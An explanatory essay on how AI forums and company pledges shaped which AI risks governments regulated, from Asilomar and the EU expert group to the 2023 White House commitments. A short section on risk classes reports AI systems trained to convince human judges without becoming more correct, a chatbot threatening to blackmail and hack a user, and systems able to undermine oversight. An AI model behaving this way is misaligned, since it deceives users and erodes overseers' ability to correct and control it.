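# How elite forums shape which AI risks governments act on

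## What these forums are and how they can influence government

Much of the international discussion about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) takes place in multistakeholder forums. These are meetings and standing bodies in which companies, governments and invited experts or civil society groups (charities, unions, campaigners) take part, without the formal standing of a treaty body. The best known are the AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, the meetings of the Group of Seven (G7) industrial democracies, the World Economic Forum's yearly gathering in Davos, and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers. None of them can pass laws, but they issue declarations, principles and codes of conduct. Governments have since enacted AI rules that cover some of the same issues. People disagree about whether the forums influenced those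 rules, especially the choice of which risks to address.

### Three kinds of forum

To judge a forum's influence, it helps to know who sets its agenda and guest list. In forums convened by companies, the companies do, and the Frontier Model Forum is the clearest example. According to *Our mission*, it is an "industry-supported non-profit" founded in 2023, funded by its member firms' fees and overseen by an operating board of their representatives. As of mid-2025, *Membership* listed Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The association concentrates on how frontier models, usually defined as the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, could help someone plan a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, or an advanced cyberattack. To join, a firm must publicly acknowledge that these models pose risks to public safety and society, so members share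 a broad view of the danger before they meet. The association says it does not lobby, but it has been willing to work with governments since its launch. Campus Technology's *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* (2023) reports a promise at the launch to cooperate with the Hiroshima process, the G7's talks on AI.

Governments convene the G7 and the AI summits and choose the subjects and the guests, including company chiefs. The host can keep the guest list short. Verdict reported that before the Bletchley summit, Matt Clifford, the British prime minister's representative, announced that only 100 people would be invited because the venue was small. Even when the host controls the list, companies may dominate the event. Adam Cantwell-Corn (2023), in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, described an open letter in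 which more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners told the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that large technology companies dominated his "closed door event".

The World Economic Forum is a not-for-profit foundation in Geneva, dating from 1971. Firms fund it and governments attend its meetings. Digital Watch's *World Economic Forum* gives its purpose as bringing leaders together to "shape global, regional, and industry agendas". In its *Annual Report 2025–2026* (2026), the foundation reported a record 973 partners and nearly 3,000 leaders from more than 130 countries at the January 2026 meeting in Davos. According to Sydney Lake's *Inside Davos’ pricey power club* (2026), there were about 400 political attendees, including nearly 65 heads of state and government, and almost 850 chief executives and company chairs. Companies pay from about $75,000 to $758,000 a year for membership, plus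 a fee for each delegate's badge, and those that pay more get panel seats and closed-door sessions with officials. At least in 2020, funders also had a say in the agenda. According to Swissinfo's *Ten questions about the World Economic Forum*, some 100 multinationals took part in agenda decisions and provided most of the funding, more than 240 million Swiss francs a year.

### Framing and agenda-setting

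A forum without legal powers can still affect what governments do by framing a problem or by keeping it off the agenda. Framing means describing a problem so that some causes, victims and remedies stand out and others drop from view, which can be done without lying. In the week before the Bletchley summit, Sunak promoted AI tools that would "clamp down on benefit fraudsters". In that description, the wrongdoer is a dishonest claimant, the victim is the taxpayer, and the remedy is more AI. Amnesty International UK objected that research had shown such tools to be discriminatory and prone to misuse. In its description, the victim is an honest claimant whom a machine has flagged, the cause is the office that bought the machine, and the remedy is regulation.

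Agenda-setting comes earlier. It is influence over which problems get discussed at all, before anyone decides what to do about them. A summit's organisers could have scheduled a session on benefit systems or left it out. If they had left it out, the participants would not have had to argue about which description was right.

The classic account of this second kind of influence is *Two Faces of Power* (1962), by the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz. Some of their colleagues measured power by seeing who won disputes over decisions. Bachrach and Baratz replied that a person or group also exercises power by confining public debate to "only those issues which are comparatively innocuous" to them (quoted in SLCC Pressbooks' *The Nature of Political Power*). For example, Robert Dahl had concluded that a citizens' commission in New Haven, Connecticut, was weak because it neither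 started nor vetoed any of the mayor's proposals. Bachrach and Baratz pointed out that the commission would have the same record if it were so strong that the mayor never proposed anything it would dislike. They added that people who dominate in this way may be unaware of it, because nobody has seriously challenged them. So a critic can accuse an AI forum of agenda-setting without alleging a conspiracy. But the critic needs some way to tell whether people are silent because of the forum's power or because they are indifferent, which is hard.

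### The classes of risk

The dispute over these forums is largely about which kinds of AI danger they emphasize. Present harms are those already documented, such as discrimination, privacy violations, disinformation and fraud. Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass death or comparable damage, for example from AI-aided weapons, major cyberattacks or loss of control of AI systems.

That last item concerns what AI systems themselves might do. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), an assessment by over 100 experts led by Yoshua Bengio that grew out of the Bletchley summit, treats a system as misaligned if it tends to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users or society. This can happen when developers train a system on an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, training on human feedback made AI systems better at convincing the people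 who judged their answers, but no better at answering correctly. Misalignment can be minor, as when an early version of a well-known chatbot threatened to blackmail and hack a user, which nobody had intended but which did no large-scale damage.

Loss of control is the severe case, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. For this to happen, according to Bengio's team, a system must be able to undermine oversight, tend to use that ability, and be deployed with enough access to do harm. In February 2026 the team judged that the systems of the time were not capable enough. Such judgements quickly become outdated, because the team also reported that the length of task AI agents could complete on their own had been doubling about every seven months since 2019.

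Present harms and catastrophic risks overlap. Criminals already use AI in cyberattacks, and a large enough attack on a power grid would be a catastrophe. A forum's discussion of cybersecurity is therefore weak evidence for either side of the argument, while discussion of biased hiring software or of AI systems resisting shutdown is easier to classify.

The International AI Safety Report, led by Bengio, is also a mild example of framing. Its 2025 edition covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. The 2026 edition leaves these out and covers only "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Bengio explains that uncertainty is greatest there and that a United Nations scientific panel can look at the rest. This division of labour is reasonable, but a minister who reads only the 2026 edition gets a list of AI's dangers that omits several well-documented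 ones.

### From pledge to law

Forums mostly produce voluntary commitments, which are published promises by a company or state that no court or regulator can enforce as such. Binding policy is a law, regulation or order that carries penalties or other legal consequences. Frontier safety frameworks, in which companies publish which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when they find them, began as voluntary commitments. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report*, and at the start of 2026 most AI risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to make parts of it legally required.

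A pledge can become law by several routes. Legislators may copy its wording into a statute, in which case the law stays the same even if a company later weakens its pledge. They may instead write a reference to an outside code into the law, which gives whoever maintains the code some control over what the law requires. A regulator may also accept compliance with a code as proof that a firm has met a broader legal duty. Firms may still be free to prove this another way, but following the code is safer and costs less, so most will do it. When a law relies on a code like this, drafting the code matters as much as the vote in parliament, and companies are often better equipped for the drafting.

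The loosest way a forum can influence government is through the officials who attend. An official might hear an idea at a summit, find it sensible and bring it home, and two years later the idea might appear in a bill, reworded and with no mention of the summit. This may well be the most common way forums have influence, and it is the hardest for an outsider to detect from documents.

### Regulatory capture and the two charges

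Suspicion of the forums draws on the older idea of regulatory capture, which the economist George Stigler put in its classic form in 1971. Stigler wrote that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation and has it "designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in *Law Proofing the Future*, 2026). In his model, large firms may welcome strict rules, such as a licensing requirement, because newcomers cannot afford to comply. *Law Proofing the Future* argues that AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, a few firms hold most of the resources, and regulators know much less than the companies do.

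*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence on policymakers. This is wider than Stigler's version, which is all that many people mean when they talk about capture in AI. It also covers successful lobbying for weak rules, or for none, if that harms the public. It excludes rules that a company obtains and that benefit the public, as well as bad rules that would have come about without the company. Contact between firms and officials is not suspicious in itself, because officials need the technical knowledge that firms have. Of the 15 channels of influence the paper lists, the experts interviewed for it named agenda-setting most often.

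Capture is hard to judge because people disagree about what "the public interest" is. Someone who worries mainly about discrimination and someone who worries mainly about engineered pandemics will look at the same law and disagree about whether anyone captured it. This disagreement has led to two opposed accusations against the forums.

One criticism is that companies use these venues to steer governments towards catastrophic risks and away from present harms. Amnesty International UK took this view of Bletchley, saying its agenda "clearly favours the interests of the tech industry". AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* compares AI executives with the cigarette manufacturers of the 1950s, who fended off regulation by calling for more research. It argues that AI companies now do so by talking about existential risk, the danger that AI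 could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) sets out a version of the criticism that does not assume bad intent, in which focusing on unlikely disasters takes limited talent, funding and attention away from people whom AI is already hurting.

If this charge is right, we would expect forum documents to focus mostly on catastrophic risks, companies to support rules against those risks while resisting rules on bias, privacy or copyright, and the resulting laws to be strict on catastrophic risks and weak on the rest. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) adds that talk of existential risk must itself cause the neglect of other harms. That is not obvious, since many people who worry about the long term also want closer oversight now. Individuals also do not seem to be so easily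 distracted. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Hoes and Gilardi in which accounts of existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe and no less worried about current harms. Officials with limited money and time may respond differently, which the study does not settle.

The opposite charge is that company-led venues steer governments away from catastrophic and alignment risks because the remedies, which include outside tests before release and a power to stop a model, would fall hardest on the firms with the most capable models. Fortune (2023) reported that just before the Bletchley summit, Meta's president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, called fears about AI a "moral panic" and warned against regulating too early. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) attributes the veto of a broad AI bill in California to intense company lobbying.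 If the charge is right, we would expect forum texts to mention loss of control vaguely and to drop it over time in favour of innovation and growth. We would also expect companies to fight binding versions of their own pledges, and laws on catastrophic risk to appear mainly where legislators had overcome company opposition.

Both charges treat "the companies" as one actor with one interest, but the record is less clear-cut. By mid-2025 Meta belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, whose members must publicly acknowledge that frontier models endanger public safety. Both charges could also be true of the same meeting. Participants could discuss catastrophe at length, crowd out discussion of present harms, and still produce nothing enforceable to prevent a catastrophe. Or both could be false, if governments would have made much the same rules without the forums.

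### Four tests of influence

Four tests help to sort these possibilities. The first is whether the forum's text came before the first serious draft of the law. A law may take years to pass, so a summit held in its last months cannot have inspired it, though it may have changed a clause. The second is whether the two texts share wording. The third is what the law's drafters say about where an idea came from. Only they know, but they may prefer to credit a summit rather than a lobbyist's email, or to credit nobody. The fourth, and the hardest to pass, is whether the rule would probably have been adopted without the forum. Proposals that predate the forum, or similar rules in countries that took no part in it, suggest that it would. Wei and colleagues include this test in their definition of capture.

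Shared wording is the weakest evidence of a forum's influence by itself, though it is the most tempting because anyone can check it. For example, several large AI developers launched the Frontier Model Forum about three months before the Bletchley summit, where governments declared in November 2023 that "particular safety risks arise at the 'frontier' of AI". Both groups may still have taken the word "frontier" from researchers who were already using it. Governments can also influence companies, which may see a law coming and adopt officials' vocabulary to look cooperative. Sometimes the same few experts advise both sides. A law can also repeat a forum's language without imposing any duty. An odd phrase or an arbitrary numerical threshold that appears in both texts is much better evidence than a common term such as "safety" or "risk-based".

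These tests work best on what a law contains, but much of the argument is about what laws and declarations omit. An omission has no wording to compare, and a drafter may not remember a subject that never came up, which is the New Haven problem again. An investigator can partly get around this by comparing successive drafts or editions of the same document, as with the bias and privacy chapters of Bengio's assessment. If a risk was in the text before a particular meeting and missing afterwards, the investigator at least has a date and a list of people to ask.

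## The first AI coalitions and principles, 2015 to 2022

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a charity founded a year earlier to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, brought AI researchers together in Puerto Rico. Two open letters followed, one on beneficial AI and one on autonomous weapons. Tens of thousands of people signed them, according to the institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017). No government had a general law on AI at the time, and officials who wanted to learn about its dangers mostly had to ask the people building it.

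### The White House on superintelligence, 2016

In May 2016 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy announced a series of workshops on AI, including one on safety and control. It then invited written comments and received 161. *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reprints extracts from some of them. MIRI studies how to keep advanced AI under control and chose comments on that subject, so the extracts don't represent the comments as a whole.

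They do show that businesses did not share a position. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI wanted public funding for research on aligning AI systems with their users' values, so that researchers could start before serious problems arose. Manuel Beltran of Boeing thought that general AI, meaning AI as capable as a person at every mental task, had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences". Tim Day of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, argued that fears of rogue AI wrongly assume a machine can acquire a will of its own, and that the real concern was people who use AI badly. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, reported that most researchers were sceptical about superintelligence, or AI far more intelligent than humans, but it still wanted a new discipline of AI safety engineering.

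The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2016, described the fear that superintelligent machines might leave humans "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst". It concluded that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy", because the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near term whether or not the fears were justified. It said the government should deal with existing security, privacy and safety problems, which would also build its capacity to handle worse ones, and fund some research on longer-term capabilities.

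Whether this reasoning works depends on how far away general AI is. If it is several decades away, practising on today's problems does little harm. If it is close, the two policies differ, because some measures, such as a limit on training the most capable models, make sense only if the fears are justified. The officials relied on what they called the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI was at least decades away. But the evidence in their report was less settled, because a footnote gave expert estimates ranging from 2030 to centuries ahead, and in a survey the report cited, half the AI researchers who answered saw at least an even chance of human-level AI by 2040.

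Industry was therefore a source of both the fear of superintelligence and the reason for setting it aside. The officials noted that "influential industry leaders" had drawn attention to the danger, and President Obama told Wired that he had talked to people like Elon Musk about it. Obama suggested watching for signs that general intelligence was coming, but had told the national security team to worry more about nearer threats. The report discussed justice, fairness and accountability separately, so it did not neglect present harms in favor of superintelligence.

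### The Partnership on AI

Two weeks before that report, Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that would develop best practices for the industry. Parloff (2016), in *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft*, reported that each firm would have one seat on a ten-member board, with academics and non-profits filling the rest. The founders said they did not intend to lobby. Parloff thought the project was meant at least partly to calm public fears, and called fears of robots ruling the earth irrational or premature. Apple joined the founding companies, and according to the Partnership on AI's *Frequently Asked Questions*, six non-profit board members joined in 2017.

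The announcement listed fairness, inclusivity, transparency, privacy and reliability as subjects. The Partnership on AI's *Tenets*, eight commitments for its members, are vaguer. Members promise to protect privacy and security, to make AI robust and understandable, and to oppose uses that violate human rights. The tenets do not mention catastrophe, loss of control or discrimination. In practice the organisation worked mostly on harms that had already appeared. Its published timeline shows that its first working groups, in 2018, dealt with fairness, safety-critical AI, labour and social effects. In 2020 the Partnership published a critique of PATTERN, a racially biased risk assessment tool, and launched a public database of AI failures.

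Five of the largest companies chose the Partnership on AI's subjects themselves and chose mostly present harms, which counts against the charge that companies prefer to talk about distant disasters. Their choice does not show whether their conduct changed. Access Now, a digital rights group, joined with reservations. In *We just became a member of the Partnership on AI*, it called ethical principles a first step that governments must match with binding safeguards. It left about a year later, in October 2020. In its resignation letter, it said that civil society's role was shrinking and that it had not seen the Partnership change its member companies' attitudes. Access Now wanted an outright ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, which the Partnership's divided membership could not endorse. A forum that includes both a product's makers and its opponents, and needs them to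 agree, can recommend how to use the product carefully but will rarely recommend that nobody use it.

Governments made little use of the Partnership's work in these years. It entered "the policy sphere" only in 2023, according to its timeline. However, the White House cited its work on documenting AI systems in 2022, in the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of non-binding guidelines.

### Asilomar, 2017

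In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a second conference, at Asilomar in California. This forum fits none of the three types well, because a charity set the agenda and chose the guests, and most of the money came from rich individuals and a philanthropic fund. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists the sponsors as Musk, the investors Jaan Tallinn and Alexander Tamas, the Open Philanthropy Project and a research centre. The scientific organising committee included people from Google, Microsoft and IBM.

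Conn lists about 155 people, including Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, both then at OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Yann LeCun of Facebook and many academics. Only a few were officials, such as Jason Matheny of IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services. Critics of the industry's conduct at the time also spoke on panels, including Anthony Romero of the American Civil Liberties Union, Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch and Kate Crawford, a researcher on AI's social effects. The Future of Life Institute's *Participants & Attendees* (2017) lists Crawford as a member of a World Economic Forum council on AI and robotics.

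Before the Asilomar meeting, the organisers compiled a long list of opinions on how to manage AI, condensed it into draft principles and asked the guests for changes. Small groups then revised the drafts on site. In a final survey, the organisers kept only principles that at least 90% of participants supported (Future of Life Institute, *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar*, 2017). Such a high threshold favours general statements and let a small minority block more specific ones. The organisers also had the advantage of writing the first draft, although the guests added several principles.

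The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) has 23 entries, and the last five cover "longer-term issues". The signatories agreed that people must plan for AI's risks, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", in proportion to their expected impact. They wanted strict controls on systems that improve or copy themselves, and wanted anyone developing superintelligence to do so for the benefit of all humanity. Earlier principles cover aligning AI with human values, avoiding a race that cuts corners on safety, and avoiding an arms race in autonomous weapons. They also cover present concerns such as privacy, liberty and explanations for automated court decisions, but none of the 23 mentions discrimination or disinformation, and job losses appear only in a research question.

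One signatory, the University of Washington computer scientist Dan Weld, objected to this emphasis at the time. Weld accepted the principle that nobody should assume a limit on future AI capabilities, but thought it implied that superhuman AI was imminent and so distracted from larger and nearer problems. Weld's examples were job losses and a terrorist who programs an AI system to kill. Since the second would also be a catastrophe, Weld was objecting to the focus on machines acting on their own, not to concern about catastrophic risk as such.

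*Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) compares the Asilomar AI conference with the 1975 Asilomar meeting, where 140 scientists, mainly molecular biologists, discussed the hazards of genetic engineering. A year later, the US National Institutes of Health made the scientists' safety recommendations a condition of research funding. Paul Berg, the main organiser, counted it a success that the scientists had avoided stricter regulation. Blue and Hogan argue that the AI conference repeated the pattern, and that it set an agenda favouring longtermism (the view that protecting people in the far future should be a priority), kept the public out and strengthened industry's control over AI governance.

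The sponsors, the invitation list and the organisers' drafting process support the first two points well. (Blue and Hogan put attendance at over 1,000, but Conn's list suggests a much more exclusive event.) The claim about industry control is weaker because no agency gave the AI principles official backing, as the National Institutes of Health had done for the biologists' recommendations, so the companies gained no official system of self-regulation from them.

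On 30 August 2018, California's legislature passed a resolution supporting all 23 Asilomar AI Principles. According to the California State Assembly, it had over 60 co-authors in that chamber. Kevin Kiley, the assemblyman who led the effort, said it would help reinforce the state's competitive edge in AI. The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) acknowledges that the principles "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations". The principles clearly influenced the legislators, who named them as their source. But a resolution like this imposes no duty on anyone, which may be one reason it passed unanimously.

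### The EU expert group and its red lines

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, took advice more formally, appointing a High-Level Expert Group on AI in 2018 to write ethics guidelines and then recommend policy. Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, counted 52 members, 23 of them from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM. Lobby associations brought the industry total to 26, half the group. The group also included four ethics experts and ten organisations working on consumer protection and civil rights. The chairman, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, sat on the supervisory board of the software company SAP. A press investigation, *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group*, reported that the Commission refused to release the members' declarations of independence because they contained personal data.

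Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and one of the ethics experts, says the group asked him and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to define "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never permit. After several workshops they proposed a list that included research on autonomous weapons, scoring citizens as in China, identifying people automatically by facial recognition, and AI systems that hide that they are AI. Industry members then pressed the group to delete the term "red lines" from the document. The final guidelines, published on 8 April 2019, contain neither that term nor the word "non-negotiable". They describe "concerns" and "tensions" that developers should weigh and document.

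The change matters because a red line forbids a use whatever its benefits, while a company can weigh a concern against those benefits. In slides for a European Parliament panel that March, Metzinger (2019) had already called the guidelines "strongly industry-dominated". He later accused companies of "ethics washing", which Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019) describes as cultivating ethical debate to stall real regulation. An extract from his newspaper article, in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, calls the guidelines "a compromise of which I am not proud", though he also thought them the best in the world on the subject.

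Ursula Pachl, a member from the European consumer organisation BEUC, supported Metzinger's version. She told Klöver and Fanta that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the lobby association Digitaleurope, had made sure "red lines" were removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment, so the account rests on people who lost the argument, though two of them told it in much the same way. Bergmann's part in the drafting shows that the company members did not all start from the same position.

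Metzinger and others had also written a section on a long-term risk, the possibility that AI systems might one day become independent of people, or conscious. They thought this very unlikely but too serious to ignore. Klöver and Fanta report that the opposition came in particular from two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, who threatened to leave the group if the section stayed. They found that only a footnote survived, in which some members counted superintelligence among the long-term risks and "many others" called this unrealistic. Their account gives no sign that Google had anything to do with the objection, though Floridi had recently been willing to join an ethics board there. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, Haggstrom (2019) says that he worked with Metzinger on text that was left out of the final guidelines, and shares Metzinger's disappointment.

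In this one document, industry weakened the language on surveillance and scoring, and academics removed most of the language on superintelligence. Neither of the two charges against the forums predicts both changes.

### The OECD and G20 principles

In May 2019, six weeks after the EU guidelines, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted the first AI principles agreed between governments. Its 36 members, mostly rich democracies, and six other countries signed up. The OECD had drawn on more than 50 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society, but governments approved the text.

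The OECD AI Principles, which governments adopted in 2019, set out five principles: AI should benefit people and the planet, respect human rights and fairness, be transparent, be robust and safe, and have someone accountable for it. The governments named privacy, discrimination and labour rights as matters to address. On safety, they wanted AI systems to work properly under normal use and foreseeable misuse. They did not mention catastrophic risk, autonomous weapons or systems that escape human control. They added that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that behaves in undesired ways only when they revised the principles in May 2024.

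The Group of Twenty (G20), which includes China, Russia and India, adopted the five OECD principles in June 2019 under Japan's presidency. Agreement was possible partly because each government can decide what fairness requires and none has to change a law. The principles still spread quickly. When a group of governments launched the Global Partnership on AI in 2020, they promised in their *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* to support AI that respects human rights and democratic values, "as elaborated in the OECD Recommendation on AI".

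### The AI Act proposal of April 2021

The European Commission was the first of these bodies to try to turn principles into general binding rules. Its White Paper of February 2020 set out options for a law. Two ethicists from the expert group criticized it in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, saying the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts.

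The proposal for an AI Act followed on 21 April 2021. It regulated AI by use. It would ban a few uses, including social scoring by public authorities and systems that manipulate people in ways likely to harm them. A much larger set of "high-risk" uses covered AI in products that already needed safety checks, such as medical devices, and AI used in eight listed areas: biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, policing, migration, and courts and elections. The provider of a high-risk system, such as a program that ranks job applicants, scores borrowers or estimates whether a suspect will reoffend, would have to manage risks, check the quality of its data, keep records, and make sure that a person could oversee the system. Chatbots and deepfakes would only need to be disclosed as AI, and most other AI would have no new obligations. The largest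 fines would reach €30 million or 6% of a company's worldwide turnover.

The expert group had dropped absolute prohibitions from its voluntary document at industry's insistence, but two years later this binding law included some of them. The Commission banned scoring of citizens by public authorities. It also banned live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions for purposes such as finding a missing child or preventing a terrorist attack. The law required disclosure, not a ban, for AI that hides what it is, and it did not cover military systems.

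The timing and the drafters' own account are both consistent with influence by the expert group. The Commission wrote that its requirements for high-risk systems derived from the group's guidelines, which more than 350 organisations had tried out. The Commission had convened the group and had reason to present the law as a product of consultation, but both texts do cover human oversight, robustness, data governance and transparency. The evidence of OECD influence is more specific, because the OECD's and the Commission's definitions of an AI system both contain the phrase "for a given set of human-defined objectives". The case for influence is weaker on the last test, whether the rules would have come anyway. The EU already had strict data protection and anti-discrimination law, and campaigners were pressing for limits on facial recognition, so something like the hiring and policing rules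 was likely without either forum.

The proposal did not cover loss of control because of how the Commission defined risk. It was based on EU product-safety law, which judges a product's danger by the manufacturer's stated "intended purpose". This works for a lift or a program that sorts job applications, but it works badly for a system that might evade its operators, because that danger comes from what the system can do and tends to do, whatever its maker intended. The Commission could later add high-risk uses, but only within the eight areas, so it could not have added a dangerous capability. The closest provision was the oversight rule, which required that a person be able to interrupt a high-risk system with a "stop" button or something similar. That rule depended on the system not resisting, and it applied only to systems in high-risk uses.

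Companies probably did not have to lobby to get loss of control removed from the proposal, because the Commission's own advisers had already reduced it to a footnote and OECD governments had not mentioned it. But the design suited the largest developers. A model that could do many tasks had no single intended purpose, so the heavy duties would usually fall on whoever turned it into a hiring or credit tool, often a smaller firm. Legislators did not add separate duties for the makers of such models until the final Act, adopted in 2024.

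## Company pledges and the G7 Hiroshima process, 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and people were soon using it for homework, computer code and legal letters. The European Commission's 2021 proposal was poorly suited to systems with so many uses. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable model. By the end of October, campaigners, companies and the G7 governments had each written down the dangers they saw in such systems. The G7 governments began with their own list but later took much of their wording from the companies' pledges.

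### The spring open letters

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, the charity that had run the Asilomar conference, published an open letter. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a pause if the laboratories could not arrange one quickly. It said that nobody was doing the planning that the Asilomar principles called for.

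The signatories asked whether machines should flood "our information channels with propaganda and untruth", whether firms should automate fulfilling jobs, and whether anyone should risk "loss of control of our civilization". They wanted regulators dedicated to AI, official tracking of the most capable systems and of large pools of computing power, watermarks on AI-generated content, independent audits, and liability for harm. Kahn (2023) reported that the first 1,100 or so signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the heads of two smaller AI firms, Stability AI and Conjecture. The number of signatories later passed 31,000.

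The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign that letter, but on 30 May they signed a one-sentence statement. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), it declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* put the number of signatories at more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers.

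The one-sentence statement proposed no remedy, so signing it required little of the leading developers, whereas a six-month pause would have halted their main project. The organisers were open about wanting to set the agenda. In *Statement on AI Extinction Signed by AGI Labs, Top Academics*, they said they hoped to move the subject "further into the overton window", the range of ideas that people can discuss without seeming eccentric. They also pointed out that executives from Microsoft and Google had signed but nobody from Meta had.

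### What the G7 governments wanted to discuss

Between the two letters, the G7 governments chose their own subjects for discussion. Their digital ministers met in Takasaki, Japan, on 29 and 30 April. On generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or sound, they wanted to discuss copyright and other intellectual property, transparency, disinformation (including manipulation by foreign states) and responsible use. At the Hiroshima summit three weeks later, the G7 leaders told ministers to set up the "Hiroshima AI process", working with the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, and to hold discussions by the end of the year. The leaders' list of subjects was almost the same as the ministers', with governance added. *Hiroshima AI Process and Reporting Framework* (Teramura and Iida, 2025), by two Japanese officials who worked on the process, reproduces both lists.

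Neither list includes weapons, extinction or loss of control. The pause letter had come out two months before the summit, and RTÉ reported that OpenAI's chief executive told US lawmakers the week of the summit that regulating AI was essential. G7 officials almost certainly knew of these warnings, but they were responding to other pressures, including lawsuits from artists and writers whose work companies had used without permission. The extinction statement came nine days after the summit ended, too late to affect the mandate.

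The OECD then sent G7 members a questionnaire asking which risks and opportunities of generative AI mattered most to them. The OECD's *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes the answers as a snapshot of the first half of 2023, meant to help guide the G7's discussions. The governments worried most about disinformation, which Asia News Network's *G7 agrees on AI-related guidelines at ministerial meeting* (2023) described as "false information and manipulation of public opinion", pointing to the elections due in 2024 in Taiwan, the United States and the European Union. Canada's privacy commissioner told members of parliament that copyright came second and privacy third, followed by the worsening of bias and discrimination (testimony on openparliament.ca).

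The survey reached only a handful of governments, so one or two different answers could have changed the ranking. The OECD also based its stocktaking on the priorities in the leaders' communiqué, which already included copyright and disinformation, so the answers partly reflect those priorities. The survey is still good evidence of what G7 officials cared about in the summer of 2023, which was not the extinction risk that the company chiefs had just signed a statement about.

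### The July pledges

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight. The companies promised to have their own staff and outside experts attack their models to find weaknesses, a practice known as red-teaming. They also promised to share information about dangers with governments and each other, protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They would develop ways to mark AI-generated images and sound, publish what each new model could and could not do, prioritise research on societal risks such as bias, and use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

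The first promise included a list of dangers. In their testing, the companies would give "significant attention" to five areas:

- chemical, biological and radiological weapons
- cyberattacks
- systems that use tools or control physical equipment
- models that copy themselves
- societal risks such as bias and discrimination

The promises about particular models covered only future ones more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and anything else then on the market, so the red-teaming promise did not apply to any product people were using that summer. The companies intended the pledges to last until regulations on substantially the same issues took effect. The Biden administration called the pledges a first step towards binding obligations and promised to work with allies on an international code of conduct. Eight more companies joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration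 Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

### The Frontier Model Forum

As part of the pledge on sharing information, the companies promised to "establish or join a forum" for developing common safety standards. Five days later, on 26 July, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum. They evidently prepared the pledges and the Forum's founding text together or drew on the same draft, since both give the same examples of society's greatest challenges, down to "early cancer detection and prevention, and combating cyber threats".

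In their founding announcement (Anthropic, 2023), the four companies said they would spend the first year identifying best practices, supporting safety research, and sharing information with governments. They would begin with a public library of tests for frontier models. Most of their research topics concerned AI systems that might not behave as intended. These included mechanistic interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), scalable oversight (supervising systems whose work is hard for people to check) and ways to detect anomalies. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that companies must ensure AI "remains under human control".

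The founders did not mention chemical or biological weapons, which came first in the White House pledges. The association has since concentrated on those weapons and on cyberattacks, shifting its emphasis from systems that might misbehave to people who might misuse them. This shift supports the charge that companies steer away from alignment more than it supports the opposite charge, though such weapons and attacks are still catastrophic risks. Misuse is also a more comfortable subject for developers because it puts the blame on someone else.

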